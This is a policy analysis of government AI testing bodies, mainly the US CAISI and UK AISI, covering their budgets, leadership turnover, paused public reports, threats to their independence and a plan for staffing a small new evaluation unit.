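The American and British budget figures come from two comparisons that roughly agree. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds $5 million to CAISI's budget, which is half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan, and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times the total.

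Top pay at the two bodies is similar, since £145,000 is worth around $190,000. CAISI's bigger problems are probably that it can afford fewer posts and competes with employers in San Francisco, where salaries are higher than in London. The government has found larger sums for other AI work. NIST is spending $20 million, twice what Congress gives CAISI in a year, on two centres run with the nonprofit MITRE that will help manufacturers and operators of critical infrastructure use AI.

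The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack, including the right to inspect models, but it needs technical experts to use them. Its staff must cover the whole AI Act, from guidance for small companies to the supervision of frontier models, so the office also relies on outside help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of contracts to support the office's safety testing. The act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can warn the office about a dangerous model.

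CAISI can borrow some authority from other agencies. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other departments, to help evaluate AI during federal procurement (NIST). A company can decline a voluntary test, but it may be less willing to do so if a customer wants to see the result.

### How CAISSI lost its directors and most of its public reports

The Biden administration created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that neither the institute nor its parent, NIST, had a permanent leader, and that people in the field feared layoffs would cripple the institute.

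In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". According to NIST, the centre now also represents American interests abroad, to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its chief of staff listed five priorities in a March 2026 presentation (NIST (2026)), including the adoption of American AI and competition with China. None was finding faults in American models, though "secure deployment" may cover some of that work.

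A body that both tests American products and promotes them has a conflict of interest. Even honest staff may find that a critical report causes trouble for colleagues who are selling the same product to foreign governments. Aviation authorities in several countries have had this problem.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's new director, but he lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join, and that an official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, which was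 in a dispute with the Pentagon.

The second account seems more likely because, unlike the department's, it gives a reason. If it is right, the government will find it harder to recruit other evaluators. Most people who can test a frontier model have worked for one of a few companies, and they will hesitate to leave a good job for one they could lose within a week because a former employer has quarrelled with the government.

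Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, replaced Burns. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official then told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department's April statement, which Mitchell quotes, called Fall "the next Director". Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

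Meanwhile the centre's work became less visible. In early May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering joint research and testing before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions. The announcement then disappeared from the NIST website without explanation (CIO Dive). Its disappearance didn't necessarily end the agreements, and the testing continued.

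In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on Wall Street Journal reporting from unnamed sources, links the instruction to fears that powerful models could help people launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

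A pause can be reasonable for a report that would show attackers how to misuse a model, but pausing every report is hard to defend because testers can publish a success rate and leave out the method. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

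The pause was only partial. In July, the centre published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. Two weeks later, it and UK AISI released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which had come out seven days earlier (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated attack called The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The centre has also kept issuing guidance, including on how to prepare for incidents during AI training and testing.

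The centre has therefore not entirely stopped publishing, but both July reports were about Chinese products. Even these left something out, according to a letter to Lutnick from Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. Khanna cites press reports that the centre no longer publishes its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the president had directed it to study in his AI plan. A testing body that reports mainly on foreign companies' faults will find it hard to persuade other countries that it is neutral.

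The centre got its third and present name in autumn 2026. The new name changed the letterhead but not the budget.

### Whether moving closer to the White House helps

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a November story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

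Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make this kind of policy. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who explained the plan to The Information said poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

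Some evidence supports this second view. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took it off the market, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer found that the results had little effect on a decision that the president's advisers and several business leaders were fighting over, and independence is not much use to testers if decision-makers ignore their work.

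The fear of political control is better supported for now, because the pause in reports has already happened, while the extra money is only a possibility. According to Gizmodo, Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the pause, so some of the staff would report to a man who has already restricted what they publish. The informality makes this worse, because an informal request to change a report can leave no trace, while an order from a formal superior may produce a memo that a congressional committee can demand.

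Influence and independence are compatible, because a government can control a unit's agenda without controlling its findings. The White House could choose the most urgent questions and see the answers first. The centre's head scientist would sign each report, and the public version would come out by a fixed date unless a named official gave written reasons for a delay. Under these rules, moving three people into the White House would matter much less.

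Congress could write that rule into law. As of July, the AI Security and Innovation Act would have made the centre's present duties permanent and raised its funding to $20 million, about a quarter of the British figure. The bill's supporters wanted more, but a House spending ceiling stopped them. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license the firms that audit AI developers. Transformer also reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, because Commerce exists mainly to promote growth. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

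A law may not be enough to protect an evaluation unit, as the Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows. Congress created the office in 1983 and later made it responsible for live-fire tests, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle's performance. The office now faces cuts of $300 million, and Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes the end of its public reports. A law to protect CAISSI should therefore guarantee its existence and specify what it must publish and when.

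### How UK AISI recruited and what could threaten it

Britain began in 2023 with a £100 million taskforce led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, who had direct access to the prime minister. Hogarth was not an AI researcher by profession but knew many, and well-regarded early recruits helped attract others. They included Yarin Gal from the University of Oxford, Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. The taskforce also signed up small specialist organisations within weeks so that it could start testing before it was fully staffed.

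The pay rules helped with recruitment. Job advertisements for the most senior technical posts offered a package of £145,000, more than half of it a "technical talent allowance" on top of the ordinary civil-service salary. This let the department pay specialists more without changing the pay scale for everyone else. The institute could also offer priority use of a national supercomputer, a chance to study models before release and a say in government policy. A researcher who cares about safety might accept a large pay cut for that combination, but probably not indefinitely.

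UK AISI has more influence than its lack of legal power would suggest. Its chief technology officer, Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre, CAISSI. This is decent evidence that the British testers are good, but weaker evidence that the Americans aren't, because companies choose what to include and CAISSI may have reported its findings privately.

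Publishing is probably the institute's best protection. Its trends report in July 2026 included results for two Chinese open-weight models (UK AISI), and in December it published its alarming findings on OpenAI's newest products. A minister who wanted to silence it would have to explain why the reports had stopped. A large technical staff also helps, because the work can continue if one person is dismissed.

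No statute establishes the UK's AI Security Institute, so ministers can replace its director, cut its budget or change its remit. They changed its remit in February 2025, when they gave the institute its current name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It may be possible to seek a company as a partner and still test its models strictly, but someone in government will sometimes want the testers to avoid offending the company.

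The institute also depends on companies' goodwill for access. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had yet to let it test models before release, despite what they had said at the Bletchley summit. Access has since improved a great deal, but a company can still withdraw it. Close ties to the prime minister and the intelligence services create another risk, because people used to secrecy may apply it too widely. Many staff will eventually want jobs at the companies they test, which calls for short, targeted cooling-off rules that suit technical employees.

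### Ways to borrow expertise

A government that can't hire enough specialists can borrow them. The costs in this table are rough estimates unless they come from a named case.

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment, a temporary transfer from another employer | All or part of one salary | Weeks to months | The person expects to go back to that employer |
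| Fellowship | One modest salary, or nothing if a foundation pays | Up to a year, if the programme recruits annually | The funder may have views on policy |
| Advisory panel | Travel and fees | Weeks for a quick opinion, months to set up | Members may own shares or receive company grants |
| University centre | $6 million for one at Carnegie Mellon | Months to agree, often years to produce results | The university may take money from developers |
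| Federally funded research centre | Probably millions of dollars a year | Weeks or months, if a contract already exists | The centre depends on the agency that sponsors it |
| Adviser to the legislature | About $22 million a year for the US office that closed in 1995 | Often more than a year for a full study | It depends on the party that controls the budget |

Secondments are the quickest way to get qualified staff. American law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension, but not from companies. This excludes engineers who would return to the firm they had just tested, but it also excludes many of the people with the most recent knowledge, so an agency may prefer to hire those people outright.

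Fellowships suit ministries and legislators' offices that need someone to read a company's claims and ask good questions. One fellow can't run a test programme, and a one-year fellow leaves at about the time they learn how the office works. Panels are better at criticising a test design than carrying it out. Their members have other jobs, and a company with a confident full-time team can outlast them.

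A university centre is good for developing methods that aren't needed urgently. In 2024, NIST gave Carnegie Mellon $6 million for a centre on testing AI. The benefits can be slow to appear and are sometimes indirect. For instance, the joint team tested Kimi K3 using ExploitBench, a public set of 41 hacking tasks that Carnegie Mellon developed.

### Research centres and Executive Order 14409

The United States also has federally funded research and development centres, private organisations that do long-term technical work for a government sponsor and are usually nonprofits or parts of universities. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint some of them as independent assessors under Executive Order 14409. The order lets the NSA both set the threshold for dangerous models and decide which models exceed it.

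The proposal names four candidate assessors: MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from AI developers. An assessor would check the evidence, but federal agencies would make the final decision.

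This deals well with the industry's influence but less well with the government's. The Federation sees the centres' existing work with the agencies involved as an advantage, but a laboratory that gets most of its income from the Defense Department has a reason not to embarrass the NSA, which is part of that department. A different sponsor for this work, such as the Energy Department, might reduce the problem. So might a rule that Congress receives the assessor's report at the same time as the NSA.

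The Federation admits the extra step would take time and money, but thinks both are manageable because the contracts and buildings already exist. Time may be the harder part, because the order allows at most 30 days of early access and an assessor that needs two weeks would use almost half of it. The centres could avoid some of the delay by checking the NSA's method once or twice a year and repeating only a sample of its results for each model.

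### The Office of Technology Assessment

All these arrangements leave the legislature dependent on experts whom the executive chooses. Congress tried to solve this problem in 1972 by creating its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. For each study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups but wrote the report themselves. They usually gave Congress several options and explained the likely effects of each, without recommending one.

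The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 reports for Congress on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing. In its last years it had fewer than 200 employees and a budget of about $22 million, which would be more than $45 million today. The new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995, partly to show that Congress would cut its own spending. Critics said it was slow and duplicated work by other bodies, and some Republicans had resented its sceptical reports on missile defence. Its supporters thought Congress had given up a cheap source of advice that both parties could trust.

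A bipartisan board did not save the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and one may not be enough to protect an AI unit. The unit also needs legislators who value its work enough to want to keep it. An 18-month study can be excellent and still arrive after the vote, and a report on frontier models might be out of date by the time it is published.

A modern Office of Technology Assessment could answer most questions in a two-page memo within a week and keep the long studies for slower subjects. It could read what CAISI and the companies had found, including the classified parts if its staff had clearances, and tell legislators which claims the evidence supported. It wouldn't need to test models itself. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it would only need to fund the office to revive it. Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal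 spending for Congress, has had a larger science and technology team that does some of this work.

### Building a unit from nothing

A new agency should start with one risk. Hacking is a sensible choice, because a test can produce a clear result within days and the agency can practise on public tasks and open-weight models. Biology is at least as important, but trials with human volunteers take much longer to organise.

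These are the first five people to hire, in order:

1. A senior administrator who knows the civil service well. This person gets an exemption from the normal pay scale, finds secure offices and shortens the hiring process. Without them, the specialists may accept other jobs while they wait.
2. A technical director who has run evaluations of frontier models. This person signs the findings, so the agency should write down in the contract who can dismiss them and for what reasons.
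3. An engineer who can build test networks and the software that connects a model to its tools.
4. A professional hacker who has broken into well-defended networks with the owners' permission, and who can tell whether a test is realistic.
5. A statistician or experimental scientist who decides how many attempts are enough, and who has the authority to say that a result proves nothing.

A lawyer from elsewhere in the government can negotiate the first access agreements part-time. If each of the unit's five employees costs $300,000 a year, including taxes and pensions, staff would cost $1.5 million. If the agency spends another $2 million on computing, contractors and secure space, the first year would cost $3.5 million, about a third of what Congress gives CAISI.

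| Part of the first year | Work to finish |
|---|---|
| Months 1 to 3 | Get the pay exemption, hire the first two people, and have a minister sign a rule on who can delay a report |
| Months 4 to 6 | Hire the other three, and repeat a published test on an open-weight model to see whether the results match |
| Months 7 to 9 | Run a joint test with an experienced body such as UK AISI, and sign an access agreement with one developer |
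| Months 10 to 12 | Test one model before its release, publish the findings, and pay an outside team to look for mistakes |

A new team can check its setup by repeating a test for which UK AISI has published a score. If the team gets a very different score, its setup probably has a fault, and it is much better to find this before advising a minister. A joint test is useful for similar reasons, and the partner's name on the report makes it harder for a government to suppress.

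Later the unit can add biologists and chemists and start building harder tests. It should probably avoid growing too fast, because a staff of 50 hired in a hurry may spend its first year organizing itself. Five good people are enough to supervise contractors and write an honest report.

An official who can't judge the unit's technical work can still watch for signs that it is failing:

- The director's post stays empty for more than three months, or two directors leave within a year.
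- Specialists leave faster than the unit replaces them, and most of them go to companies whose models they tested.
- Reports stop, or cover only foreign companies' models.
- The unit gets access to a model so late that the company has already announced the launch date.
- Ministers make decisions about a model without asking for the test results.
- Every report reassures the reader. A unit that tests many frontier models and never finds a serious problem is probably running weak tests or leaving things out.
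- Staff rely on the developer's own figures because they have no time or computing power to produce theirs.

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation. If several appear together, the official should interview people who recently left, since they risk less by explaining what went wrong.
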